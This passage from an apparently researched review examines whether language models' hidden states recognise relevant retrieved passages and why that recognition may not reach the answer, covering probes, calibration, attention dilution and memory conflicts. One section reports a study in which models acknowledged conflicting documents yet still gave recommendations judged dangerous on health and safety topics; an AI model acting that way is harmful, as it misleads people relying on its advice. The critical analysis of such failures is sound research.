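In practice, a prompt usually contains several passages. Yeh and Li combined one relevant passage with three distracting or three random ones, in random order, and found that the final states stayed close to those for the relevant passage alone. They conclude that a single relevant passage anchors the model and that accuracy is "largely preserved". They recommend retrieving more passages, as long as at least one has a reasonable chance of being relevant.

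Their accuracy figures don't support this for hard questions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the three models and four question sets, compared with the relevant passage alone. In the last row, all 20 search results replace the single relevant passage.

| Passages in the prompt | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and three random | −2.1 | −2.5 |
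| Relevant and three distracting | −5.5 | −13.7 |
| All 20 search results | 0.0 | −9.0 |

Distracting passages lowered accuracy in all 24 combinations of model, question set and difficulty, which is much harder to attribute to chance than any single result. On hard questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 62.1 to 47.8 per cent on Natural Questions, and Qwen's fell from 81.0 to 57.1 per cent on PopQA. Individual figures are noisy because some of the hard groups have fewer than 50 questions. For example, Qwen's accuracy on the same hard PopQA questions rose to 93.8 per cent with random passages, probably mostly by luck.

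Yeh and Li's conclusion makes more sense given their baseline. They compare the mixed prompts with prompts that contain only distracting or random passages, and any prompt containing the answer does well by comparison. Gemma, for instance, got 0.6 per cent of the hard Natural Questions right with a distracting passage alone. The easy questions are also a weak test of whether the model can pick out the relevant passage, because it may be answering from parametric knowledge. People need retrieval for the hard questions, where a relevant passage offers only partial protection.

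Other papers report similar results. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave nanochat, a small open model, a passage containing the answer together with the top-ranked search result that did not contain it. In every arrangement, the model was less accurate than with the answer passage alone. In *UNREAL* (2026), the relevant text was always present, but adding passages picked by a search system did more harm than adding the same number of random ones. This difference grew with the number of passages.

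By one measure, the hidden states barely reflect this damage. Yeh and Li trained a probe to tell prompts with only a relevant passage from prompts with added distracting ones. On the three factual question sets, the probe was right between 46 and 74 per cent of the time, even though the models' accuracy on hard questions dropped by 8 to 24 points. (StrategyQA is an exception, with the probe right 98 per cent of the time for Gemma and 93 for Llama.) Either small differences that the 16-number summary of the states leaves out are enough to change the answer, or the distracting passages have their effect later, while the model is writing.

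### Picking out one passage among several

The probes so far classify a whole prompt by the passages it contains. To be useful in ordinary RAG, a relevance signal would need to show which passages in the prompt to rely on. Lu and colleagues' probes located one document among 30, but the experiments did not vary how closely the other documents resembled it.

Some later work looks for this information in attention rather than in hidden states. *AttnComp* (2025) measured how much attention each head gives to the sentences in a long article that support the answer. In Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, certain middle-layer heads were particularly good at picking out these sentences. The other sentences came from the same article, so these heads were doing more than detecting a change of subject. *Sentinel* (2025) calculates, for every head, the share of attention that each sentence receives from the last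 prompt token. A small classifier serves as the probe, converting these shares into a usefulness score for the sentence.

A model's attention vectors can carry some information about which passages are relevant, even without any training on relevance. *UNREAL* split long texts into chunks and compared each chunk's attention vectors in an unmodified Nemotron-3-Nano with those of the question. The resulting ranking put the evidence near the top more often than chance would.

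*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) comes closest to testing whether probes on hidden states can tell relevant documents from distracting ones when both are active at once. The system converts each document into a small set of extra weights and applies several sets together, instead of putting the documents in the prompt as text. In a Gemma model, probes best identified the document containing the answer at around layers 6 to 10, by which point the other documents had already begun to affect accuracy. Additional components trained to filter out the distracting documents did not learn to do so reliably.

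How well hidden states separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones therefore depends heavily on the kind of irrelevant passage. They clearly separate relevant passages from random ones, and in instruction-tuned models this often determines whether the model answers at all. When passages are shown one at a time, simple classifiers using hidden states distinguish relevant passages from near misses with about 70 to 95 per cent accuracy, at least when the prompt raises the question of whether the answer is there. When relevant passages and near misses appear in the same prompt, the models carry some information about which are relevant, but nobody has yet shown that a hidden-state probe can pick the right one as reliably.

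## Do hidden states judge relevance better than the model does when asked?

Locating a passage is easier than answering from it, so a fairer test is to ask the model whether the passage is relevant. Its answers and the probe's predictions can then be scored against the same human labels.

Bernardelle and colleagues ran this test on six instruction-tuned models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. In three of them, the probe agreed with human assessors clearly more than the model's stated judgement did. In the other three, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, the stated judgement agreed more under a strict definition of relevance.

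### Six models as relevance judges

The main test set was TREC Deep Learning 2020 (DL20), a shared test for search engines. It has 54 queries, and human assessors graded 11,386 query–passage pairs from 0 to 3. A grade of 1 means the passage is related to the query but does not answer it. The lenient cut-off counts grades 1 to 3 as relevant, so it includes many passages that do not answer the query. The strict cut-off counts only grades 2 and 3, which is closer to the distinction between relevant and distracting passages.

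The researchers prompted the model to consider what the searcher wanted, how well the passage met that need and how trustworthy the passage was, and then to write a score. Each layer had its own probe, which used hidden states from the same run. The researchers divided the queries into five groups and tested on each group in turn. They trained the probes on some of the remaining queries and used the others to choose the layer.

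Raw accuracy would be misleading here, because a judge who rejected every passage would be right 68 per cent of the time under the lenient cut-off. Bernardelle and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = rm + (1-r)(1-m)$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the human and model labels agree. The humans label a share $r$ of the passages relevant and the model labels a share $m$ relevant. $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the model assigned its labels at random. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when the labels agree on every passage.

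| Model | Lenient: stated | Lenient: probe | Strict: stated | Strict: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.381 | 0.354 | 0.333 | 0.272 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.321 | 0.344 | 0.353 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.306 | 0.364 | 0.375 | 0.324 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.185 | 0.346 | 0.168 | 0.248 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.241 | 0.379 | 0.165 | 0.237 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.193 | 0.331 | 0.182 | 0.237 |

Under the lenient cut-off, the probes all score between 0.33 and 0.38, while the stated judgements score between 0.19 and 0.38. So the six models seem to contain about the same amount of decodable information about relevance, but differ much more in what they write when asked.

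The smaller differences are weak evidence because lenient scores typically varied by 0.05 to 0.10 between the five groups of queries. Llama's gap (0.346 against 0.185) is substantial, but Qwen2.5's (0.354 against 0.381) is not. Choosing the best layer in hindsight would have raised the lenient probe scores by at most 0.014, so an unlucky choice of layer doesn't explain the results.

Under the strict cut-off, the stated judgements of all three Qwen models beat every probe in the table, including the probes on other models. A linear probe on one layer evidently misses some of the information these models use when they write a judgement. This result counts against any general claim that hidden states are the better judge. Someone who wanted relevance labels could do as well by choosing a good model and asking it as by using a probe.

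Search researchers mostly use relevance labels to compare search engines. Bernardelle and colleagues ranked the official DL20 entries by the human labels, by the probe's labels and by the model's stated labels. For Llama, Aya and Gemma, the probe's ranking was much closer to the human ranking than the ranking from stated labels was. Qwen2.5's stated labels already agreed well with the human ones, which left the probe little to improve. The probes' advantage was clearest for the order of the whole list and under the lenient cut-off. The results were mixed on a measure that gives most weight to the top few systems, which matters for finding the best one.

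Bernardelle and colleagues also tested whether the signal carries over between languages. They took 250 queries in each of seven languages (English, Chinese, French, Arabic, Japanese, Swahili and Telugu) from MIRACL, a collection of questions and Wikipedia passages, and paired each query with one relevant and one irrelevant passage. Probes trained in one language worked in the others, though less well than probes trained in the language being tested, and they worked best in the middle to late layers. The probes therefore can't depend entirely on the vocabulary of one language. They could still be using a general cue such as word overlap between the query and the passage, although the researchers argue that such a surface cue would peak in earlier layers.

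### A perfect ranking with a poor cut-off

Llama's low score could mean that it can't tell which passages are relevant, or that it ranks them well but says "relevant" far too often.

Suppose 20 of 100 passages are relevant. A model ranks them perfectly, with all 20 at the top, but calls the first 60 relevant. Its AUROC is 1, because every relevant passage ranks above every irrelevant one. It labels the 20 relevant passages correctly, along with 40 of the 80 irrelevant ones, so $p_o = 0.60$. Chance agreement is $p_e = 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.44$, which gives

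$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} \approx 0.29$$

A probe trained on human labels would learn both how to rank the passages and where humans put the cut-off for relevance. If it ranked them as well as the model does and put the cut-off in the right place, its kappa would be 1. The gap between 0.29 and 1 would then come entirely from the model's misplaced cut-off, not from hidden knowledge about any passage. The model is miscalibrated, and changing the cut-off would fix it.

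Much of the gap between probes and stated judgements on DL20 seems to come from models calling too many passages relevant. Under the lenient cut-off, the human assessors called 31.7 per cent of the passages relevant, while Llama called 76.5 per cent relevant, Gemma 76.8 and Aya 72.0. At those rates, even a perfect ranking would give a kappa of only about 0.25 for Llama and Gemma and 0.31 for Aya. These maximums are below the scores of the same models' probes, so better ranking alone could not have closed the gap. Qwen2.5 called 33.8 per cent relevant, close to the human rate, and it is the only model whose stated judgement beat its probe under the lenient cut-off. The bias is worse on MIRACL, where exactly half the passages are relevant. Aya called 95 per cent of all passages relevant there, which would limit its kappa to about 0.09.

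The published rates also allow a rough estimate of how well Llama ranks the passages. Its kappa of 0.185 implies that it labelled as relevant about 94 per cent of the relevant passages and about 68 per cent of the irrelevant ones. For Qwen2.5, the figures are about 60 and 22 per cent. If each model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for relevant passages and one for irrelevant ones, both pairs of figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.77. Llama would then separate the passages as well as Qwen2.5 does, and only its cut-off would be wrong. Moving the cut-off so that Llama labelled 31.7 per cent of the passages as relevant would raise its kappa to about 0.39, slightly above its probe's 0.346. The real scores may not follow such curves, and the published kappas are averages over five groups, so this shows only that miscalibration could plausibly account for the whole gap.

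Other models have the same bias. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for yes-or-no relevance labels on DL20 and its 2019 predecessor. The models labelled 19 to 45 per cent of the passages relevant when humans had not, and made the opposite error on 2 to 11 per cent.

Yu and colleagues also found that the models gave their chosen label an average probability above 95 per cent whether it was right or wrong. Recalibration might still help, because averages of probabilities so close to 1 can hide large differences in odds. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 for a "relevant" label look almost the same, but their odds differ by a factor of about 100, and a cut-off between them would separate them easily.

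A better cut-off would not fix every error. When Yu and colleagues added the query to the start of irrelevant passages, Gemma gave most of them the highest grade. Those passages would rank at least as high as the relevant ones, so no cut-off could separate the two. A probe on Gemma's hidden states might make the same mistake, but Bernardelle and colleagues did not test their probes on altered passages.

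### Judging whether an answer is supported

The gap between probing and asking is much larger on a related task. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave a language model a source text, a question and an answer that another model had written from that source. They averaged the reading model's hidden states over the answer's tokens in a middle layer, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer contained anything the source did not support. Support is different from relevance, because an answer can be entirely faithful to a useless passage. The reading model also did not write the answer, so its hidden states are not direct evidence of what the writing model encoded.

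The researchers trained the probes on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the unsupported parts. On 2,700 held-out answers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 across four reading models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then asked the same models whether any part of the answer was unsupported. Using the probability of "Yes" as a score gave an AUROC of 0.418 to 0.728.

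The wording of the question might explain this gap, but a badly placed cut-off can't, because the AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Rathmayr and colleagues wrote one prompt with no examples, did not tune it for any model, and describe the resulting scores as lower bounds. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.418, which is worse than guessing and suggests that something went wrong with the prompt for that model. Using only the length of the answer gave 0.664, about the same as asking the smallest model.

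The 15,090 labelled answers probably account for much of the rest. LettuceDetect, a text classifier with 396 million parameters, was trained on the same collection and reached 0.864, only 0.015 to 0.030 below the probes, without using any of the four models' hidden states. The type of label mattered too. When the researchers trained probes to predict whether answers to general questions were correct, without any source text, the AUROC on RAGTruth fell to between 0.642 and 0.723, roughly what asking the better models achieved. Those probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

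### Giving the output the same help

The obvious control is to let the model's output learn from labelled examples as well. One way is to use the probability $p$ that the model gives to "relevant", rather than the word it writes, and correct it with two fitted numbers:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a x + b)}}, \qquad x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The number $b$ shifts all the scores up or down, and $a$ spreads them out or squeezes them together. If $a$ is positive, the ranking stays the same.

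*Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to relevance judgements but did not compare the results with probes. FLAN-UL2, an older Google model tested in the paper, wrote the lowest grade for 4,793 of 5,000 passages on a set of Covid-19 searches, so its written labels were almost useless. Its probabilities were far more informative, with an AUROC of 0.872 on DL20 when using the strict cut-off and including the human assessors' own grading instructions in the prompt. Fitting the two numbers on 2,257 labelled passages from the 2019 test reduced the mean squared error of the probabilities on DL20 from 0.186 to 0.133.

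Their results also suggest that the wording of a question affects the scale of a model's scores much more than their ranking. They asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the same relevance question in eight wordings. On the 2021 test, its error ranged from 0.196 to 0.322 across the wordings. After correction, no wording did more than 0.01 worse than the assessors' own question.

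The correction did not always work for other kinds of search. For FLAN-UL2, using the same two numbers on four other collections increased the average error from 0.177 to 0.199. A suitable cut-off evidently depends on the collection, and a probe that has learned one group of assessors' standards could fail elsewhere for the same reason.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, made the full comparison for logic rather than relevance. They gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and half contained a small change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time because its score for "YES" was always higher than its score for "NO". But the gap between the scores tended to be larger for valid conclusions, and it separated them from invalid ones with an AUROC of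 0.887. The researchers fitted a single new cut-off for this gap on some logical structures and tested it on others. They also tried prompts with four worked examples.

| Method, Qwen3-0.6B | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Asking | 50.0 |
| Asking, with one fitted cut-off | 81.0 |
| Asking, with four worked examples | 81.4 |
| Asking, with long written reasoning | 90.2 |
| Linear probe | 89.8 |

The fitted cut-off and the worked examples removed more than three quarters of the gap between asking the model and using the probe. They appear to work in much the same way. The examples moved the average score difference from 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off to almost exactly at the cut-off, and largely kept the conclusions in the same order.

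The probe kept a small advantage in ranking. Its AUROC was 0.076 higher than that of the output scores for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but only 0.010 higher at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 higher at 8 billion. Although the overall difference at 4 billion parameters was small, the probe was right on 63 per cent of the 82 conclusions that the model got wrong. Villuri and colleagues therefore recommend comparing probes with the model's output probabilities, not just with its written answers. They used artificial tasks and leave open whether the pattern holds on natural data with noisier labels.

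The choice of baseline matters in other work too. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to estimate a direction in the hidden states. On factual multiple-choice questions, this direction picked the right answer up to 32 percentage points more often than the model's own answer probabilities did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap was 38 to 52 points. The answer probabilities had no help from labelled questions, so this comparison also favours the hidden states.

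*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a large advantage for hidden states over asking the model only on TruthfulQA. Asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, about as good as using its hidden states. On TruthfulQA, asking gave 0.48 and the hidden states gave 0.93. The paper attributes this gap to the model confidently asserting the misconception, so that its output probabilities reflect that misconception. A persuasive near miss might mislead a relevance judgement in a similar way. If so, recalibration would help less with distracting passages than with ordinary ones, but this is an untested guess.

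In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), by contrast, the probe was better than the model's stated confidence only in calibration. The two were about equally good at ranking which forecasts would turn out right, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence. But the stated confidence was too high for likely events, and its average calibration error was 0.093, against 0.044 for the probe.

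Labelled examples can also improve the model itself. Liu and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question–answer pairs and compared its accuracy with that of a probe on the original model. The fine-tuned model was more accurate than the probe on two question sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points, and less accurate on the third, by 1.7 points. However, *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024) found that fine-tuning and calibration improved older models' answers about word meanings, but the probes still did better.

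For passage relevance, no published study seems to have compared a probe with a recalibrated output from the same model, or with a prompt that includes worked examples. Bernardelle and colleagues used only the score that each model wrote, although the probabilities behind those scores would have been available in the same run. A cut-off could be fitted to those probabilities on the probe's training queries, and the resulting labels compared with the probe's on the same held-out queries. If Llama's corrected labels still fell short of 0.346 under the lenient cut-off, the remaining gap would be a better measure of the relevance information missing from its output.

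## Where is the relevance signal lost on the way to the answer?

When a probe picks out the relevant passage but the model still answers wrongly, there are three main possible explanations. The passage may get too little attention weight to affect the answer. The model may attend to the passage but misread it, or answer from memory or another passage instead. Or the model may register a problem, such as two contradictory passages, but respond as if there were none.

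Some of these are ordinary reading errors rather than recognition–use gaps. If the model bases its answer on the Fowler and Baker passage but garbles the names, the answer still reflects the passage's relevance.

### Too little attention

Because attention weights add up to 1, a head can rank the relevant passage first and still take very little from it. As a simplification, treat each of $N$ passages as a single token, and suppose that a head's raw score for the relevant one is higher than its score for every other by $\Delta$. The relevant passage then gets the weight

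$$\text{share} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + N - 1}$$

With $\Delta = 5$, the relevant passage receives 23 per cent of the weight among 500 passages but only 1.5 per cent among 10,000, even though it ranks first both times.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed this in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, which they trained to respond to a search query with the four-digit code of the best document in its prompt. On queries from MS MARCO, a web search collection, the model was right 95.8 per cent of the time with 500 documents, 18.8 per cent with 5,000 and 0.2 per cent with 10,000, which is about a million tokens. In one of the later layers, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. The overall size of that output barely changed, but almost all of it now came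 from irrelevant documents.

At every collection size, though, individual heads ranked the relevant document first more often than the model named it. This is a gap between recognition and use, but the measure of recognition is generous. One version counts a success if any of a layer's 16 heads ranks the document first, even though the model has no signal for which head is right on a given query. The heads' rankings also got worse as the collection grew.

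The best evidence that dilution caused the collapse is that countering it raised accuracy. Gollapudi and colleagues scaled the raw scores in proportion to $\log N$, which makes the relevant document's advantage grow with the collection, and limited how many documents some layers could attend to. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2 to 20.0 per cent. A conventional search model built from the same Qwen model scored 20.2 per cent. Dilution therefore explains the near-total failure but probably not most of the remaining errors. The collection was full of near misses, which both models may have been unable to tell from the right document.

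*DySCO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a task where the model must follow a path through a graph given in the prompt. As the prompt got longer, heads that specialise in retrieval kept ranking the right link highly, but the attention weight on that link fell in all heads.

Ordinary RAG prompts contain perhaps 5 to 20 passages, so dilution by the number of passages should matter much less. With five passages and $\Delta = 5$, the relevant one would get 97 per cent of the attention weight. It would get only 29 per cent if $\Delta$ were 0.5, as it might be when the other four are near misses. But a head with such a small margin barely distinguishes between the passages, so in short prompts low attention may reflect weak recognition more than a failure to use a recognised passage.

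More simply, a model can miss the evidence because it never opens the page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models with web search on facts that had changed since their training. In 53.6 per cent of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own search tool, answered from the short previews in the search results. In a controlled version with a fixed set of results, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed an outdated claim about a sports player in 14 of 50 cases, all without opening a page. It made no such errors when the player's Wikipedia page was placed in the prompt. These failures are not recognition–use gaps, because hidden states can't encode anything about text the model never received.

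### Attending to the evidence and still getting it wrong

Some of the clearest evidence that attending to the relevant text is not enough for a correct answer comes from models that read text as images. Converting a long text into page images can cut the number of tokens to about a third. The model divides each image into patches and attends to them as it would to words. *Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention four such models gave to the patches containing the relevant text. In roughly the first half of the layers, those patches received no more attention than the rest of the page. Their share then rose sharply and stayed high through the last layer.

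Attention to the evidence followed nearly the same pattern when the answer was wrong. In two of the models it was slightly lower for wrong answers, but still clearly higher than attention to the rest of the page. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models usually find the evidence and that the main difficulty is using it.

To test this, they redrew the pages with the evidence at 1.5 times its original size and changed nothing else. They used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different Wikipedia passages. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 31.5 to 47.9 per cent. Enlarging the evidence corrected about a third of the wrong answers, but it also made about one in six of the right answers wrong.

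That test relied on human labels to locate the evidence. Their proposed remedy, AGAR, uses the model's own attention instead. It takes the patches with the most attention in the upper half of the layers, enlarges the words in them, and asks the question again. The table shows scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, with 100 as a perfect match:

| What was enlarged | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
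|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.7 | 63.8 |
| Random patches | 41.8 | 63.7 |
| The whole page, slightly | 41.4 | 64.4 |
| The patches with the most attention (AGAR) | 46.9 | 66.5 |

AGAR's advantage over random patches shows that the model's attention contains useful information that its first answer did not fully use, but not why that answer failed. The pages used small, 9-pixel type, so the larger words may have been easier to read. Enlarging the whole page is a weak control for this, because the researchers enlarged it only enough to match AGAR's token count, about 9 per cent above the original, while AGAR made the selected words 50 per cent larger.

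Another experiment suggests that a good part of the loss comes from competing text, not just poor legibility. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.0 on HotpotQA with only the two relevant paragraphs on the page. Adding eight distracting paragraphs, presumably without making the type smaller, cut the score to 39.4. AGAR recovered 10.6 points.

However, I don't think the attention curves prove that the models preferred the right passage. The curves compare attention to the evidence with average attention to everything else on the page, most of which is harmless. A single misleading sentence could attract more attention than the evidence without raising that average much.

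### The right page and the wrong value

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates search errors from reading errors in newer models. The benchmark has 15,000 questions about real PDF documents, and human annotators marked the pages that support the answers. Each model saw either those pages alone or the three pages that a search system ranked highest. The useful comparison is on questions where the top three included every supporting page, so the model had all the evidence plus some pages it did not need.

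On those questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the supporting pages alone. When the search missed a supporting page, they lost 35 to 39 points. Most of these models' losses therefore come from the search system, and one or two unnecessary pages do little harm.

Two older Google models were far more sensitive. Even with complete evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. In 87 per cent of these errors, the model cited the right page but extracted the wrong value. The prompt and image resolution were the same in both conditions, and the difference disappeared for single-page documents, where both conditions supplied the same page. This suggests that the additional pages interfered with reading.

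How to classify these errors depends on where the wrong value came from. If Gemini took it from the wrong cell of a table on the cited page, the error is a reading error, though the other pages helped cause it. If Gemini took the value from another page but cited the right one, the error is closer to a recognition–use gap. Sourati and colleagues interpret the errors as failures to extract the answer from the right page, which would make most of them reading errors.

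Models often make reading errors even when they are given only the supporting pages. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in that setting, at 81.7 per cent. On tables from financial reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 27.7 per cent with the right pages and 68.5 per cent when the researchers added a typed copy of the tables, so it evidently had trouble reading the tables from an image.

Small models can fail more crudely, by producing answers unrelated to the passage. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 wrong answers from four models of up to 7 billion parameters that had been given the passage containing the answer. For each model, between 61 and 100 per cent of the wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with that passage. There is no reason to call this a recognition–use gap without evidence that the models' hidden states registered the passage as relevant.

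### Retrieved text against memory

A model can also extract the right answer from a passage and then give a different one. *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) traces attention between the answer words in a passage, the question and the end of the prompt, and describes four overlapping stages in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models. The model first processes the passage, then combines it with the question, then carries the result to the position where the answer begins. In the fourth stage, in the last layers, the passage's answer competes with what the model learned in training.

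The passage's relevance made a difference mainly at the stage where the model combined the passage with the question. Information flow between the two was weaker for less relevant passages. Wang and colleagues then blocked that flow at each stage in turn, and blocking it at this stage affected the final probabilities most when the passage was relevant. They infer that the model judges relevance at this stage. This would fit the probe results, which are usually best in the middle layers, but the experiment is hard to interpret. The paper's formula, text and figure caption describe different changes in probability. Also, cutting the link between the question and a useful passage should matter more than cutting the link to a useless one, whether or not the model judges relevance there.

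Their evidence for competition in the last layers agrees with Yeh and Li's suggestion that late layers favour parametric knowledge. But parametric knowledge can also help when a passage is supplied. When they switched off a small set of units in Llama-3-8B that were active mostly when it answered from memory, its accuracy with a relevant passage fell from 56.0 to 49.4 per cent, whereas it should have risen if parametric knowledge mainly got in the way. Switching off the units associated with reading passages lowered accuracy more, to 43.3 per cent.

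Walters, Chen and Toni studied this competition in cases where the model gave the wrong answer, using footballers who had recently changed clubs. The prompt contained a fact sheet naming the old club, followed by the player's current Wikipedia page, which named the new one. To see how the answer developed, they applied the model's final output step to the hidden state at each layer and compared the scores for the two clubs.

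When qwen3-8b answered correctly, the new club's score rose above the old club's in the upper layers and stayed higher. When it answered wrongly, the new club scored higher at first, but the old club scored higher in the final layers. The same reversal appeared in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In gemma-4-31b, the old club scored higher from the start. Even when the models answered wrongly, the page raised the new club's score, but it mostly failed to lower the old club's.

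This is about as close as these studies come to showing a recognition–use gap as it happens. The hidden states of qwen3-8b favour the new, correct club a few layers before the model names the old one. But the fact sheet also stated the old club, so the model may have copied it from the prompt rather than recalled it from parametric knowledge. The researchers only observed the hidden states and did not test whether keeping the new club ahead in the later layers would correct the answer.

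In other cases the model relies too much on retrieved text. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimated how much different parts of the prompt contributed to Llama-3-8B's answers. Each of the 667 questions required several steps of reasoning and came with both supporting and unhelpful passages. When the model answered wrongly, it had done less early processing of the question and had connected it sooner to answer words that matched the retrieved text. Guo and colleagues think the model relies on text that resembles the question before it has worked out what the question means.

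They tried to correct this while the model was running. In the early layers, they strengthened attention within the question and halved attention to the retrieved passages. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the emerging answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, a net gain of about 34 correct answers. They tested the change on the same questions in which they had found the pattern, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The change reduced early attention to relevant and irrelevant passages alike, so it can't have worked by directing the early layers to the right passage.

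Guo and colleagues did not test whether relevance was decodable when the answer was wrong. If the model had not properly processed the question, its hidden states may never have distinguished the supporting passages from the others. The error would then be a failure of comprehension rather than a loss of the relevance signal.

The two studies suggest that the right amount of reliance on retrieved text varies. The models that named an old club needed to give the Wikipedia page more weight, while Llama-3-8B did better when the passages had less influence early on. Always favouring either retrieved text or memory would probably fix some errors and cause others.

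### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, studied models that acknowledge a conflict between their documents but still give a dangerous recommendation. They ran four-turn conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. Each turn added documents to those already in the prompt, some of them misleading. The third turn asked the model to reconcile the evidence, and the fourth asked what to do. They used a keyword search to check whether the third response acknowledged a contradiction, and a small language model to judge whether the final recommendation was dangerous.

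| Model | Acknowledged a contradiction (%) | Final recommendation judged dangerous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 67 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 39 |

The models that acknowledged contradictions more often also gave more dangerous advice, but four models are too few to say much about that. The more informative comparison is within each model:

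$$\delta = P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{acknowledged}) - P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{not acknowledged})$$

If noticing a conflict made the model safer, $\delta$ would be clearly negative. It was within 0.10 of zero for all four models.

Changing the prompt gave similar results. When Yu and colleagues told Llama-3-8B that it was acceptable to express uncertainty, it acknowledged contradictions 92 per cent of the time, up from 24, but the share of dangerous recommendations also rose, from 39 to 47 per cent. The same prompt worked much better for Qwen2.5-7B, where acknowledgement rose from 51 to 87 per cent and dangerous recommendations fell from 67 to 35 per cent.

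The measurements behind these figures are poor. The automated judges agreed little with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.12 to 0.38) and labelled two to four times as many answers dangerous as people did. They often flagged responses that discussed a risk without recommending it. The keyword search was also crude, and the word "however" accounted for 41 to 68 per cent of the acknowledgements it found. Random errors in either measure tend to hide a real relationship, so noisy labels would be expected to give a $\delta$ roughly near zero even if noticing a conflict did help.

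The human labels therefore matter much more. Two annotators labelled 450 pairs of responses and agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.66 for safety. On their labels, $\delta$ was between −0.022 and +0.013 for the four models. Bad automated labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but this doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If a model had 100 pairs, with half of them acknowledging a contradiction and 15 per cent ending dangerously, the margin of error on $\delta$ would be about ±14 percentage points.

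Some of the more striking results did not hold up when humans checked them. According to the automated judge, instructing Mistral-7B to reconcile the evidence first increased its dangerous recommendations from 18 to 57 per cent, but human labels showed 6 per cent before and 5 after. The paper also reports that dangerous recommendations rise with model size, from 55 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 94 at 32 billion. But a different judge scored the largest model, and that judge overstated danger more. In a small human-labelled sample of cases where the model acknowledged a contradiction, the share that ended in a dangerous recommendation still rose with size, from 33 to 91 per cent.

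Yu and colleagues also trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states at the third turn. It predicted whether the later recommendation would be dangerous with an accuracy of 0.645, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They take this as a sign that the model represents the danger but does not use it. I find this unconvincing because the probe did best at layer 0, the lowest layer tested, where the model has done very little processing, so the probe may be responding to the wording of the prompt. The study also had only six scenarios, so the probe could have learned which topics tended to end badly.

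The model also paid two to four times as much relative attention to words such as "conflicting" when its recommendation was dangerous, so it does not seem to have overlooked the contradiction. But this is a correlation in 100 responses, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether changing this attention would change the recommendation.

Even if the main finding holds, it shows a different kind of gap. The model has already written that the documents conflict, so this information is not hidden. But a model can detect the conflict without identifying which document is right, and answering from the wrong one is then an ordinary error of judgement. It would be a recognition–use gap only if the model's hidden states marked the misleading document as unreliable, which the probe did not test.

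### Telling a gap from a reading error

A useful starting point is to ask the same question with different evidence. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compares a model's score with no evidence, with the supporting passages alone, with the full set of documents, and with passages chosen by a search system. For either of the last two conditions, written $c$, the share of the possible benefit that the model obtains is

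$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{alone}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

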